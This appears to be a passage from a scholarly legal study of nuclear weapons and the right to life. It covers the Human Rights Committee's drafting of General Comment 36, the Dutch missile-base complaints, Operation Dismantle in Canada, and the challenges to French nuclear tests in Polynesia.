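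The UN Human Rights Committee's *Summary record of the 3288th meeting* (2016) shows that members disagreed openly on 5 July 2016. Mr Bouzid did not want a softer text to replace paragraph 6 of General Comment 14, and Mr de Frouville said he would object to any retreat from it. Mr Ben Achour wanted to go further and declare that the mere existence of weapons of mass destruction was contrary to Article 6 and a crime against humanity.

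The Chair, Mr Salvioli, called it "imprudent" to declare possession a crime against humanity. He pointed out that the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (1968) legally allows the nuclear States it recognises to keep their weapons. He also thought that paragraph 6 contained too little about the right to life itself. Mr Rodríguez Rescia argued that whether something is a crime against humanity depends on how people use a weapon, and that a massacre with conventional arms can be one too. Mr Politi said that the Committee could safely refer to the use of chemical or biological weapons as a crime, but that customary law on nuclear weapons was not settled.

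Shany reminded his colleagues that they needed a consensus. He also claimed that the International Court of Justice had given examples of lawful nuclear use, such as when no civilians died. That overstates the Court's opinion. Some States had argued that small, "clean" strikes would be lawful, and the Court said it lacked a sufficient basis to decide whether they were right.

The opponents of the 1984 wording largely won. The UN Human Rights Committee's *Summary record of the 3296th meeting* (2016) shows that, a week later, Shany presented a draft in which threat or use "may amount to a crime under international law", where the previous draft had said "would in principle". But the critics of a softer text also won a change. The rapporteurs had dropped "prima facie" before "incompatible" because it implied that some uses might, on closer inspection, be compatible with the right to life. After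 a member asked whether a threat could be a crime against humanity, Rodley had the word "threat" put in square brackets to mark it as undecided.

The Committee then invited comments. Clark counted 173 formal submissions on its website, including 107 from non-governmental organisations and 23 from States, and compared the process to a "massive legislative lobbying effort". In the meantime, on 7 July 2017, a UN conference had adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans threats as well as use. Several commentators asked the Committee to remove the brackets around "threat", and it did.

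At the second reading in April 2018, members added acquiring, selling and transferring to the list of forbidden activities and kept the reference to reparation for victims. Some wanted to mention accidental use because General Comment 14 had done so, according to UN Geneva's *Human Rights Committee Continues to Discuss Draft General Comment* (2018). The members put the new treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons in a footnote. Yuji Iwasawa, then the Chair, warned them to interpret the law as it was, not create new obligations. The Committee adopted the whole comment by consensus on 30 October 2018.

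### From the 1984 list to paragraph 66

Nuclear weapons now take up one paragraph of a comment that covers everything from abortion to policing. Paragraph 66 differs from the 1984 text in most of its particulars:

| Subject | General Comment 14 (1984) | General Comment 36, paragraph 66 (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Nuclear | All weapons of mass destruction, "in particular nuclear weapons" |
| Use | Should be prohibited | Incompatible with respect for the right to life |
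| Threat of use | No mention | Incompatible with respect for the right to life |
| Production and testing | Should be prohibited | States must refrain, "in accordance with their international obligations" |
| Possession | Should be prohibited | States must not stockpile and must destroy existing stocks, with the same qualification |
| Deployment | Should be prohibited | No mention |
| Criminality | Everything from production to use should count as a crime against humanity | Threat or use "may amount to a crime under international law" |
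| Accidents | A danger that adds to the threat | States must take adequate protective measures |
| Victims of tests or use | No mention | Adequate reparation |

Clark thinks the new text is more emphatic than the 1984 language, while some members had feared it would be softer. Both are partly right. The new text is stronger on threat and use, where the Committee states what Article 6 already means instead of expressing a wish, but it is weaker on possession and criminality.

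How far the Committee retreated on possession depends on the phrase "all in accordance with their international obligations". Clark asks whether this refers to duties that bind every State, or to duties that vary with the weapons treaties each State has joined. If they vary, paragraph 66 does not require the United States to destroy its arsenal, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges it to negotiate towards disarmament and sets no date for destroying weapons. The words "must" and "destroy existing stockpiles" favour the stricter reading, but the drafting history favours the looser one. The Committee rejected a proposal from the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom to require States to support the prohibition treaty, and its Chair had just warned against inventing obligations. The looser reading is probably the most that the Committee's members could agree on.

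The phrase "may amount to a crime" is also unclear. Clark suggests it could mean that only some uses are criminal, or that the law does not yet quite criminalize use. It is also unclear whether the criminal would be a person or a State.

General Comment 36 also raises a difficulty about the use of nuclear weapons. The Committee accepts that killing in accordance with the law of armed conflict is generally not arbitrary, much as the Court had held in 1996. Yet paragraph 66 treats the use of nuclear weapons as incompatible with the right to life, with no exception for a nuclear torpedo fired in mid-ocean or for a State fighting for survival. The Committee reconciles the two positions by describing weapons of mass destruction as "indiscriminate in effect". If every nuclear explosion is indiscriminate, none can comply with the law of armed conflict, but the Court had not been willing to assume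 that every one is.

### What the nuclear States objected to

The nuclear-armed States that commented raised objections to the Committee's authority and to its reading of the law. Rietiker and Ware both campaign for nuclear disarmament, but they quote the main objections at some length in *Threat and use of nuclear weapons contrary to right to life* (2019).

The United States argued that the parties to the Covenant had never authorised the Committee to determine their obligations. It said that States should fill any gaps in the treaty by amending it, with each free to decide whether to accept what were in effect new duties. UN Geneva's *Human Rights Committee Resumes Discussion on Draft General Comment* (2017) reports that Australia and Japan also challenged the Committee's mandate, but does not connect their objections to nuclear weapons in particular.

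Russia argued more narrowly that weapons treaties have limited membership, and that the Committee could not lawfully extend their terms to all parties to the Covenant. This is a strong objection to the passage on stockpiles, whose list of forbidden activities closely follows the prohibition treaty, which no nuclear-armed State has joined. The qualification about States' "international obligations" partly addresses the objection but weakens the passage.

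France and the United Kingdom disputed the substance. France held that the law of armed conflict defines the right to life in war and does not categorically prohibit nuclear weapons. The United Kingdom rejected the sentence on threat or use but accepted that "indiscriminate use" would be incompatible with Article 6. Its disagreement with the Committee therefore comes down to the narrower question of whether a nuclear weapon can ever be used discriminately, which depends partly on physics and targeting.

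The British government also said it would pay reparation only where it was legally liable and where "causation and proof of loss have been demonstrated". That condition is very hard to meet for cancers that follow low doses of radiation.

There were other complaints about overreach. The International Law Blog's *The UK and the Right to Life* (2017) reports that Britain thought the draft's paragraphs on wars of aggression belonged in an "aspirational document" and lay outside the Committee's mandate. Britain also denied that the right to life ranks above other rights.

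### The replies

Rietiker and Ware answer the American argument by pointing to Article 40(4) of the Covenant, which lets the Committee send States "such general comments as it may consider appropriate". This establishes that the Committee may publish its opinion on nuclear weapons, but it leaves unanswered the more important part of the American objection, that States need not accept that opinion.

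The Committee's members answered that part of the challenge in October 2017. Some thought the challenge "could be quite hazardous" if other States copied it. They maintained that States had accepted the Committee as the primary interpreter of the Covenant, but conceded that a general comment is not legally binding. Shany called general comments an authoritative interpretation of binding obligations. His description is consistent with their concession, since the duty comes from the treaty and the comment is only evidence of what the duty is. But it gives a State that reads the treaty differently only two reasons to change its mind, the quality of the Committee's argument and the Committee's standing.

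Brazil supported the Committee on the substance. It cited Judge Cançado Trindade of the International Court of Justice, who considered that nuclear weapons violate the right to life of present and future generations. It added that security doctrines based on threatening to end life on earth have no place in a legal order. IALANA relied on older rules, including the UN Charter's ban on threats of force and a 1977 treaty's ban on threats meant mainly to terrorise civilians. A nuclear State would answer that it threatens retaliation to prevent an attack, and that the Charter allows self-defence. The Court's 1996 opinion supports both sides, because it held that a threat is unlawful if carrying it out would be unlawful, but left the extreme case of self-defence undecided.

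This reflects a disagreement about where human rights law comes from. The United States holds that a State owes only what it agreed to. Burroughs disagrees, writing in his preface to Clark, Smith and colleagues (2021), *Human Rights Versus Nuclear Weapons*, that the basis of human rights does not ultimately lie in what governments do or agree. The Committee's position is somewhere in between, since it claims only to interpret a treaty that States signed but interprets it generously.

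The Committee's members were not sure how far they could go beyond its case law. In a debate on autonomous weapons in April 2018, recorded in the UN Human Rights Committee's *Summary record of the 3481st meeting* (2018), Ben Achour remarked that the Committee sometimes set new rules without case law and sometimes refused to because it did not want to act like a legislature. Iwasawa thought it should codify the interpretations it had already developed in its case law. The Committee had little case law on nuclear weapons to codify. The footnotes to paragraph 66 cite weapons treaties, the 1996 opinion, General Comment 14 and one review of France, but no decision on an individual's complaint.

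### Questions to the nuclear States

That review took place in 2015. Every party to the Covenant must report periodically on its compliance, and the Committee replies with criticisms and recommendations called concluding observations. Through these reviews the Committee can also question the United States and the United Kingdom, which have not accepted the complaints procedure. Of the five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises, only China is not a party to the Covenant.

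In 2015 the Committee noted that about 98.3 per cent of claims over damage from France's tests in the Pacific between 1966 and 1996 had been rejected, and it recommended that France compensate the victims. Because the request concerned past harm, France could comply by changing its compensation rules while keeping its nuclear forces as they were, which is much easier for a nuclear State than giving up its weapons. The recommendation also gave the Committee its own precedent for the sentence on reparation in paragraph 66.

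Campaigners have tried to use the new text to challenge nuclear policy. The Basel Peace Office's *Submission to the Human Rights Council regarding UK nuclear weapons policies* argues that British nuclear policy fails to comply with Article 6 as the Committee interprets it in General Comment 36. The Human Rights Council, a separate UN body made up of governments, reviews every UN member's human rights record, so groups can raise paragraph 66 there without first finding a victim or going to court.

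### What a general comment can do

A general comment can establish that a subject falls under a right. After 1984, a State could hardly tell the Committee that nuclear weapons had nothing to do with Article 6. The Committee can also use a comment as a standard when it reviews States, and other courts can cite it. In a 2010 judgment about Ahmadou Sadio Diallo, a Guinean businessman, the International Court of Justice said that it should give "great weight" to the Committee's interpretation of the Covenant, though it was not obliged to follow it. Fourteen years earlier, the same Court had not mentioned General Comment 14. The difference may be partly due to the period, but a court can also make much less use of a text about what the law ought to be.

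Clark quotes a survey by the legal scholar Kerstin Mechlem in which opinions range from general comments having no legal value to their being authoritative interpretations. Rietiker adds that they may help to form customary law, the unwritten rules that bind States through their general practice and their belief that the law requires it. That route is difficult for nuclear weapons because nuclear-armed States have kept their arsenals and objected in writing, and the Court said in 1996 that it could not find a customary ban while so many States relied on deterrence.

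A general comment cannot prove an individual complainant's case. Someone living near a missile base could cite General Comment 14 to show that nuclear weapons are a grave threat to life, and her government could agree. She would still have to show that the threat affected her in particular, and the 1984 text did not help her do so because the Committee had described a danger to all of mankind.

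## Missiles and nuclear strategy: the Dutch communications and Operation Dismantle

In 1990, several thousand Dutch citizens tried to base an individual complaint on General Comment 14, objecting to American nuclear missiles that the Netherlands had agreed to host near the town of Woensdrecht. Canadian peace groups had already gone to court in Canada over tests of American cruise missiles there. Neither government intended to harm its citizens. Both groups mainly feared a Soviet attack, so their claims depended on what another government might do.

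### The base at Woensdrecht

*E.W. et al. v. The Netherlands* (1993), the UN Human Rights Committee's decision on the Dutch complaint, sets out the history. In December 1979, NATO ministers decided to place 464 cruise missiles and 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles in Western Europe. In June 1984, the Netherlands agreed to take 48 of the cruise missiles if the United States and the Soviet Union had not reached an arms control agreement by 1 November 1985. The deadline passed without an agreement, and three days later the Dutch and American governments concluded a treaty on the deployment. The Dutch parliament approved the treaty by 79 votes to 69 in the lower house and 45 to 28 in the Senate, according to *Deployment of cruise missiles in Europe* (1987), an article on the litigation.

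Builders converted the Woensdrecht air base between April 1986 and November 1987. On 8 December 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. NATO's plans for Woensdrecht then lapsed, and no cruise missiles reached the Netherlands.

By then the opponents were already in court. A foundation called Ban the Cruise Missiles coordinated the suit, and some 20,000 people had agreed to be plaintiffs. The District Court of The Hague held in May 1986 that it had no jurisdiction. Three weeks after the INF Treaty, the Court of Appeal ruled that only Parliament could review whether a treaty was compatible with the State's other international obligations, so it assumed the missile treaty was lawful. In November 1989 the Dutch Supreme Court rejected that reasoning and considered the plaintiffs' arguments itself, but concluded that neither deploying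 the missiles nor using them as the treaty envisaged would violate international law. Unlike E.H.P. at Port Hope, the plaintiffs had taken their case to the highest national court.

A year later, 6,588 Dutch citizens complained to the Committee. Their main argument was that a missile base is a target, and that the Warsaw Pact had probably added Woensdrecht to its list once the conversion began. They cited World Health Organization and US Army documents on the effects of a nuclear strike. They said fallout from a single warhead of the cruise missile's size would kill everyone in an area of 90 square kilometres.

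They also argued that the government could make them accessories to a crime against humanity, because the Dutch constitution lets the State require citizens to help defend the country. The Netherlands called this implausible, and the Committee did not discuss it separately.

They relied on *Soering v. United Kingdom* (1989), in which the European Court ruled against extraditing a man to a real risk of inhuman treatment. They reasoned that if exposing someone to a real risk is enough for a violation, nobody has to wait for a nuclear attack before claiming one. They accepted that the danger from the cruise missiles had ended in December 1987, but argued that a past violation still counted.

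The Netherlands replied that a decision the government never carries out cannot violate anyone's rights. It added that every citizen has an interest in not being exposed to an enemy's wartime response, but that this interest alone does not make anyone a victim.

### Three steps to inadmissibility

The UN Human Rights Committee declared the complaint inadmissible on 8 April 1993. It repeated its 1984 statement that nuclear weapons are among the greatest threats to life, but said that the complaints procedure "was not designed for conducting public debate over matters of public policy", such as disarmament.

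It is unclear how much weight the Committee gave this remark, which it did not present as a ground for rejecting the complaint. The remark is better read as a warning that complainants cannot use the procedure simply to get a ruling on a policy, however dangerous, than as a general rule against complaints about public policy. Such a rule would exclude far too much, because the Committee regularly decides complaints about the death penalty and immigration, which are also matters of public policy.

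The Committee then rejected the State's objection that the complaint was an *actio popularis*. The complainants' counsel had argued that the Covenant would be useless against large-scale violations if a complaint failed because many people said they were affected. The Committee agreed that any number of people may complain together, provided that each of them is a victim.

The complaint failed on that proviso. A person must show that an act or omission of the State has already adversely affected her enjoyment of a right, or that such an effect is imminent, for example because of an existing law, a court decision or an administrative practice. The Committee found that neither the preparations nor the weapons had violated, or were about to violate, the complainants' right to life in a way that was "specific to each of them". It gave almost no further explanation.

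"Imminent" is a stricter test than "more than a theoretical possibility", the Committee's wording in the case of the Mauritian wives. For example, a one-in-a-hundred chance of dying in a nuclear attack during the next ten years is more than theoretical, but few people would call it imminent. The complainants' counsel cited the Mauritian case, but the Committee did not apply the test from that case or explain why it used a different one.

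The State's lead argument was that the missiles never came, but the ruling also covered weapons already in place. The complainants had objected to nuclear weapons that, by their account, were already at Dutch bases, including artillery, Lance missiles and bombs for F-16 aircraft. The Netherlands answered that they had never challenged those weapons in the national courts. The Committee could have rejected this part of the complaint for failure to exhaust domestic remedies. Instead it held that the "continuing deployment" of these weapons did not make the complainants victims either.

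The phrase "specific to each of them" could mean that each complainant must prove her own case, which is compatible with thousands of people complaining together. It could also mean that each must face a danger the rest of the population does not share, in which case nobody would qualify as a victim of a danger that threatened everyone. The first meaning fits better with what the Committee had just said about large groups. Under that reading, a family living beside the perimeter fence might succeed, while someone across the country would fail.

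The complaint was badly suited to testing this because it covered 6,588 people as a group, and the argument about targets applied to some of them much more than to others. Counsel offered to supply their statements about how the deployment had affected them individually, but the Committee did not mention the offer in its reasons. The Committee would have had to say more about what "specific" meant if the complaint had come from fifty households in Woensdrecht.

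The UN Human Rights Committee repeated its remark about public debate seven months later, in *E.C.W. v. The Netherlands* (1993). Dutch courts had convicted a doctor from The Hague of obstructing traffic after he twice sat down in the road to the Woensdrecht base. He argued that they should have excused him because Dutch nuclear strategy violated the Covenant. The State had acted against him personally, but the Committee held that his conviction for a traffic offence raised no issue about the right to life.

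### Aalbersberg and the meaning of "imminent"

The third Dutch complaint, *Aalbersberg and 2,084 other Dutch citizens v. Netherlands* (UN Human Rights Committee, 2006), challenged a legal position rather than a missile or a base. The State held that using nuclear weapons could sometimes be lawful, and the complainants said this position put many lives at risk, including their own.

They had spent years in the Dutch courts, together with the Association of Lawyers for Peace, seeking a declaration that the government must not cooperate in using nuclear weapons. The District Court appointed three experts, partly to advise on whether civilians can rely directly on the laws of war. The Court of Appeal dismissed the case in 1999 because the plaintiffs had not shown a realistic and specific threat that the Netherlands would use them. In December 2001 the Supreme Court agreed that there was no realistic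 threat of use. It noted that the International Court of Justice had not declared every use illegal, and it said that foreign policy and defence were matters for the political authorities.

The European Court then rejected a similar application in September 2002. Because those proceedings were over, they did not prevent the Committee from considering the complaint.

The complainants tried to distinguish the 1993 decision, which concerned the deployment of nuclear weapons, from their own complaint about use. They also argued that the Supreme Court's judgment created a new danger by giving the government more freedom to use nuclear weapons. This was a sensible argument, because the Committee had said that a court decision could make a violation imminent. But the judgment did not order or authorise anything. As the Netherlands replied, the Supreme Court had only declined to say that nuclear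 weapons were illegal in all circumstances. The State added that it had no policy of using them against its own citizens on its own territory.

The Dutch complainants' most interesting argument was that imminence is "of a completely different order" for nuclear war. The UN Human Rights Committee records the argument in a sentence or two, but it can be developed. A person facing execution may have weeks to ask for interim measures, while a person facing a nuclear strike may have a few minutes' warning or none. If "imminent" means close in time, a complaint about nuclear war will be premature until there is no time left to hear it. One could therefore argue that a graver harm should count as imminent even when it is less probable or further in the future.

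One objection is that this would make nearly everyone a victim for as long as nuclear weapons exist. The European Court later relied on much the same objection in the Swiss climate case. Even under a relaxed test of imminence, complainants would still have to show a specific violation. In the arguments that the Committee recorded, the complainants did not explain why Dutch legal doctrine threatened them more than it threatened anyone else in the Netherlands.

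The Committee addressed none of this. In one paragraph, it repeated the 1993 test almost word for word, changed the issue to "the State's stance on the use of nuclear weapons", and found that the arguments did not show an existing or imminent violation. This was predictable because the link between the State's stance and the complainants' possible deaths was weaker than in the Woensdrecht case. But the Committee did not explain how anyone could complain in time about a danger that comes without warning.

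### Operation Dismantle in the Canadian courts

The Committee said very little about causation in the Dutch cases, but Canadian judges had discussed it at length a decade earlier. In July 1983 the Canadian government decided to let the United States test cruise missiles in Canada. Operation Dismantle, a peace organisation, and 26 other groups sued on 20 July (Pendergrast 1983). They relied on section 7 of the Canadian Charter, which protects life, liberty and security of the person.

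A comment in a New Brunswick law journal, *Operation Dismantle, Inc. et al. v. Her Majesty The Queen*, sets out how they said the tests would endanger Canadians:

- Cruise missiles were so hard to detect that nobody could verify a treaty limiting them.
- The tests would increase the American military presence in Canada and so make the country a likelier target.
- An enemy would not detect a missile until about eight minutes before impact. It would therefore adopt "launch on warning", firing its own missiles as soon as its sensors reported an attack, which would make an accidental war more likely.

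The government asked the Federal Court to throw the case out before trial. Justice Cattanach refused, because he found a "scintilla", or trace, of a legal claim. He compared the government to the landowner in *Rylands v. Fletcher*, a nineteenth-century English case about a reservoir that flooded a neighbour's property. On this analogy, someone who brings a dangerous thing onto his land may be liable for what foreseeably escapes.

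Five judges of the Federal Court of Appeal unanimously reversed him in November 1983, for varying reasons. Several objected that the dispute was about policy, and Justice Marceau thought that courts could not deal with "mere potential situations". The headnote to the Federal Court of Appeal's *Operation Dismantle Inc. et al. v. Canada* (1983) also records a holding that the Charter does not protect people against private individuals or foreign powers. Justice Hugessen explained that otherwise a nervous citizen who feared a mugging could demand a permanent police escort.

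The mugging example does not fit Operation Dismantle's claim well, because the nervous citizen complains that the police have failed to protect him from a danger they did not create, while Operation Dismantle alleged that the government had made an attack more likely. A closer comparison would be a police force that published the citizen's address and the hours when he was out. Even the law journal comment, which called the foreign-power argument "unassailable", accepted that one could treat the tests as the Canadian government's own act.

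Marceau also suggested that the plaintiffs' claim might have survived if they had pleaded that the tests created a "state of vulnerability" instead of relying on a nuclear attack. The harm would then already have existed, which would have removed the timing problem, but the plaintiffs would still have had to show that the tests made Canadians more vulnerable.

### Two ways to lose in the Supreme Court

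The Supreme Court of Canada dismissed the appeal with costs on 9 May 1985. All six judges agreed on the result but gave two different sets of reasons, which Young (2010) summarises in *Operation Dismantle v. The Queen*.

Chief Justice Dickson, writing for five judges, held that the link between the government's decision and the alleged harm was "too uncertain, speculative and hypothetical" to support a claim. Whether the tests endangered Canadians depended on how foreign governments would respond, which a court could only guess. He thought it just as possible that the tests would help deter a war. He therefore saw no prospect that the plaintiffs could prove their case at trial.

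Justice Wilson thought it was too early to decide whether the plaintiffs could prove that the tests increased the danger, because they had not yet called any evidence. In her view, even a court with serious doubts should not prejudge the question. She therefore assumed that the tests did increase the danger and asked whether that would breach section 7.

She concluded that it would not. Governments constantly make choices that raise or lower the risks people face, and a higher risk is not automatically a violation. A State may have to expose its citizens to danger to protect the community from an external threat, as when it declares war to preserve the nation's liberty and so makes some citizens more likely to die. She proposed a strong presumption that section 7 does not cover a government's dealings with other States when the government has not directed its action at any member of its own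 community.

Wilson was more generous to the plaintiffs than Dickson on evidence but harsher on the law. A better-documented case about a more predictable danger might succeed under Dickson's approach, but under Wilson's the plaintiffs would have lost even with a Soviet target list that included their own towns. The Dutch government argued similarly in the Woensdrecht case that exposure to an enemy's response does not in itself violate anyone's rights.

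All six judges rejected the government's claim that courts cannot review defence decisions. The law journal comment had correctly predicted that the case would fail, but wrongly expected it to fail because judges could not address the issue. Canadian lawyers still rely on the judges' ruling that they can review such decisions. *Canadian cases in public international law in 2023* cites it in criticising a judge who had invoked the American doctrine that courts should stay out of political questions. But the power of review may matter little in practice. Double Aspect's *Operation Dismantle at the Olympics* (2012), a post on a Canadian constitutional law blog, describes the judgment as asserting sweeping judicial power but using it with great caution.

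### The German ruling of December 1983

The German Federal Constitutional Court had faced the question first, since West Germany was to host 108 Pershing II and 96 cruise missiles. In *Pershing II and Cruise Missile ... Decision I* (1983), the court accepted that a serious danger to life can sometimes amount to a violation, as it had said in earlier cases about nuclear power stations. But scientists can examine the sources of risk in a power station, whereas the danger from the missiles depended on Soviet decisions, and the judges knew of no reliable way to measure how far the deployment increased it. They also reasoned that, whatever the evidence showed, the constitution did not make Germany answerable for an attack provoked by the deployment, because the attack would be the independent decision of a foreign State that Germany could not control.

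### Unprovable, or only uncertain?

The German and Canadian judges faced the same difficulty. A government does something, another actor may react, and the reaction may kill people. Dickson thought a court could only speculate about such a sequence, "even with the best available evidence". This is wrong as a general claim about other people's choices.

Whenever courts decide an extradition case, they predict what foreign officials will do. In *Soering*, the harm would have come from decisions by American prosecutors, judges and prison authorities, and the European Court still held that Britain would be responsible if it handed the man over. That judgment is hard to reconcile with the second German reason, although it came six years later and under a different treaty. The positive duty to protect life also covers some dangers from criminals, who choose to commit their crimes. A claim therefore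 cannot fail merely because somebody else makes the final decision.

The evidence of risk was weaker in the missile cases than in extradition cases. An American prosecutor works under published laws and has a record in similar cases, but the Soviet leadership had never had to decide whether to launch a nuclear attack on a country because of its cruise missiles, so there was no record to consult. It was also unclear whether the missiles would raise or lower the risk. Extraditing a man to a place that has the death penalty can only increase his chance of being executed there, whereas accepting missiles might make war more likely by alarming the other side or less likely by deterring it. If a court cannot tell whether the government has raised or lowered the risk, it has no basis for finding a violation, however terrible the harm would be.

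This was a serious problem for Operation Dismantle, because it complained of a danger to Canada as a whole. It also faced a problem that did not depend on how Soviet leaders would react. The missile was American, and the United States could presumably have tested it elsewhere. If so, most of the dangers in the pleadings would have arisen even if Canada had refused. The German judges similarly said that the danger of a Soviet attack might have existed even without the deployment.

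The people living next to Woensdrecht had a better argument. Their risk in any year was the chance of a nuclear war multiplied by the chance that the enemy would hit their town if war came. Deterrence might reduce the chance of war, but a missile base would almost certainly increase the chance that the town was hit in one. Suppose the base raised that second chance from 10 per cent to 80 per cent. The residents would be safer only if the missiles cut the chance of war to less than an eighth of its previous level. Few supporters of deterrence would claim that 48 missiles could do that.

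A court could have heard military experts on the second number and considered what was known of Soviet doctrine. Not all of this evidence would have favoured the residents. Woensdrecht was already an air base, so it may have been a target before anyone proposed putting missiles there, and a war that destroyed other Dutch bases could have killed the residents anyway. But these are ordinary disagreements about facts, which a court can try even if the size of the risk is uncertain.

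An English judge did make a finding of this kind in 2012, when residents of a London apartment block objected to the army's plan to put a missile system on their roof during the Olympics. He found that the missiles did not make the building a more likely terrorist target. Double Aspect doubts that this was a real decision on the evidence, because the judge seems to have accepted everything the general in charge told him, and the residents had little prospect of finding a better-placed expert. The difficulty of challenging official experts is a practical weakness in such claims, and it would have been worse in the 1980s, when the relevant intelligence about Soviet targets was secret.

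Dickson's reasoning therefore works much better against a claim that missiles endanger a whole country than against a claim by the neighbours of a base. Wilson was right that a court should be slow to call a claim unprovable before seeing the evidence. But better evidence would probably not have saved the neighbours' case. They would still have had to persuade the Committee that an attack was imminent while the superpowers were negotiating, and to answer Wilson's point that a State may expose some of its people to danger to defend the rest.

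## French tests in the Pacific: Tauira v. France (1995) and Bordes and Temeharo v. France (1996)

The Dutch and Canadian claims about missiles depended on what a foreign enemy would do. The French citizens who opposed nuclear tests in Polynesia in 1995 were challenging explosions that their own government planned to set off within months, on atolls where it had been testing since 1966. They still lost, because neither the Commission nor the Committee accepted that they were victims.

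### The last six tests

France moved its nuclear tests from Algeria to the Polynesian atolls of Mururoa and Fangataufa in the 1960s. *Radiological Impact of Atmospheric Nuclear Weapons Tests at Mururoa and Fangataufa Atolls* reports 41 atmospheric tests there, beginning in July 1966, and 147 underground tests.

Atmospheric nuclear tests scatter radioactive debris on the wind, and people downwind breathe it in and eat it with their food. Underground tests should leave most of the debris in the rock, so people worry about leaks and about the rock giving way. France stopped atmospheric tests after 1974 and suspended all testing in April 1992.

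On 13 June 1995, President Jacques Chirac announced a new series of underground tests. France planned eight by May 1996, according to The Independent, but carried out six. The complaints and the tests ran side by side:

- 25 July 1995: Greenpeace France asks the Conseil d'État, the highest French administrative court, to annul Chirac's decision.
- 26 July: Vaihere Bordes, John Temeharo and Noël Narii Tauira, all of Tahiti, complain to the Committee.
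- August: the Commission registers a complaint by Tauira and 18 other people.
- 5 September: France carries out the first test.
- 29 September: the Conseil d'État rejects Greenpeace's request.
- 4 December: the Commission declares Tauira's complaint inadmissible.
- 22 December: a European Community court refuses to intervene.
- 27 January 1996: France carries out the last test.
- 22 July 1996: the Committee declares the remaining complaint inadmissible.

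The complainants had asked the Committee for interim measures under which France would hold off testing until an independent international commission had found the tests harmless. The UN Human Rights Committee's *Mrs. Vaihere Bordes and Mr. John Temeharo v. France* (1996) records that the Committee refused the request at two sessions, but gives no reasons. After the refusal, the complainants had to prove that the tests were dangerous, and by the time the Committee ruled on that, the tests had been over for almost six months.

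### The Conseil d'État and the "act of government"

Greenpeace challenged President Chirac's decision to resume nuclear tests in the Conseil d'État, the obvious court for challenging a presidential decision. The court rejected the request in a single paragraph of reasons (*Association X, requête numéro 171277*, 1995). France had suspended its tests to support a disarmament initiative, and Chirac was resuming them as a preliminary to negotiating a treaty. The judges held that the decision was inseparable from the conduct of France's foreign relations, so no court could review it. French lawyers call such a decision an *acte de gouvernement*, or act of government.

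The judges therefore never considered whether the tests were dangerous. In Operation Dismantle, by contrast, the Canadian Supreme Court had accepted that judges could review a defence decision.

In January 1996, France told the Committee that the complainants should have challenged Chirac's decision in the Conseil d'État and could not assume that this would be futile. But the Conseil d'État had dismissed exactly that challenge almost four months earlier, which made France's argument even less convincing than Canada's similar one against E.H.P.

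France's argument about compensation was stronger. The complainants could have asked the authorities for money and, if refused, sued in the administrative courts, which can hold the State liable without fault. But they wanted to prevent the tests, and compensation could only have come afterwards. The Committee did not have to settle the argument because it rejected the complaint on other grounds.

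### Danielsson and the court in Luxembourg

New Zealand also challenged the tests at the International Court of Justice, asking it to re-examine a case about French testing that it had closed in 1974. According to the Court's *Summary of the Order of 22 September 1995* (1995), it rejected the request by twelve votes to three because the earlier case had concerned atmospheric tests and the new ones were underground.

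Three residents of Tahiti turned to European Community law instead. The treaty that created the European Atomic Energy Community requires a member State that plans "particularly dangerous experiments" to take extra safety measures and to get the opinion of the European Commission in Brussels on them first. (This Commission was the Community's executive and was separate from the human rights Commission in Strasbourg.) If the experiments are liable to affect another member State, the Brussels Commission must also consent. The residents argued that the tests could affect Pitcairn, a British island about 800 kilometres from Mururoa.

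The European Commission had sent inspectors to Polynesia in September. They found the monitoring generally satisfactory, but France had kept them out of some facilities and withheld some information. On 23 October, after receiving more data from France, the Commission concluded that the tests presented no perceptible risk of significant exposure and that the rule on dangerous experiments therefore did not apply. Helm, in *Santer backs down over French tests*, called the Commission's new position a "remarkable retreat".

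In *Marie-Thérèse Danielsson, Pierre Largenteau and Edwin Haoa v Commission* (1995), the three residents asked the Court of First Instance of the European Communities to suspend the October decision. They feared both radiation and tidal waves. In 1979 a bomb had jammed halfway down its shaft at Mururoa, and France exploded it there, causing a large underwater landslide. The residents argued that the Commission had violated their right to life under the European Convention and the Covenant by failing to protect them from these dangers.

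The court's President refused. People challenging a decision addressed to someone else had to show that it affected them because of attributes or circumstances that set them apart from everyone else. The President held that this decision concerned the applicants only as residents of Tahiti, "in the same way as any other person residing in Polynesia". Even personal injury from the tests would not be enough, because anyone in the area could suffer the same injury.

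This test was much stricter than the Committee's. In the Woensdrecht case, the Committee had accepted that any number of people could be victims, as long as each was affected. Under the Luxembourg test, a danger that threatened a whole population equally gave nobody the right to sue. The President added that individuals could still go to their national courts, which could refer questions of Community law to Luxembourg. A French suit based on the atomic energy treaty might have fared better than Greenpeace's, but the Conseil d'État's ruling gave the applicants good reason to doubt it.

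France also argued that a suspension would end the programme for good, because it had promised to carry out no tests after May 1996 and the court could not decide the main case by then. But without a suspension, the programme would be over before any judgment. The President's interim decision would therefore settle, in practice, whether the tests took place.

### Tauira: how to complain about a future harm

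The 19 applicants in Strasbourg all lived in French Polynesia. Some had worked on Mururoa, and some had unexplained illnesses with symptoms such as paralysis and hair loss. They relied on the right to life, the ban on inhuman treatment and the rights to private life and property. According to European Voice's *Request denied for order to halt nuclear testing* (1995), they also claimed that France had chosen Mururoa because French public opinion would accept tests there more readily.

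The Commission began with the general rule that an individual cannot normally use the complaints procedure to prevent a violation. The Convention refers to victims and violations, requires people to exhaust domestic remedies first, and provides for compensation, all of which imply that the violation has already happened.

The European Commission of Human Rights then accepted an exception for applicants with reasonable and convincing evidence of a personal risk. The European Court still uses this test.

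The Commission said that nuclear energy carries inherent risks, whether its use is civil or military, but that many other human activities do too. Pointing to those risks does not make anyone a victim. Applicants must argue in detail that the authorities have taken inadequate precautions and that this makes harm so probable that it amounts to a violation. The consequences must also not be too remote.

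That passage is the most useful part of the decision for later complainants. It means that a State can violate the Convention by running a hazardous activity carelessly, even before anyone is hurt. It also lets complainants focus on specific carelessness rather than the general danger of the technology. For example, a family living beside a nuclear reactor could rely on inspection reports about cracked pipes without having to show that reactors should not exist.

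### Why all nineteen failed

The Commission found no evidence of inadequate precautions. Nobody disputed that the risk of contamination had fallen sharply since France stopped testing in the atmosphere. The parties knew of only one accident in an underground test, in 1979, when a bomb jammed. The applicants had not shown that France had failed to do what was necessary to prevent another accident.

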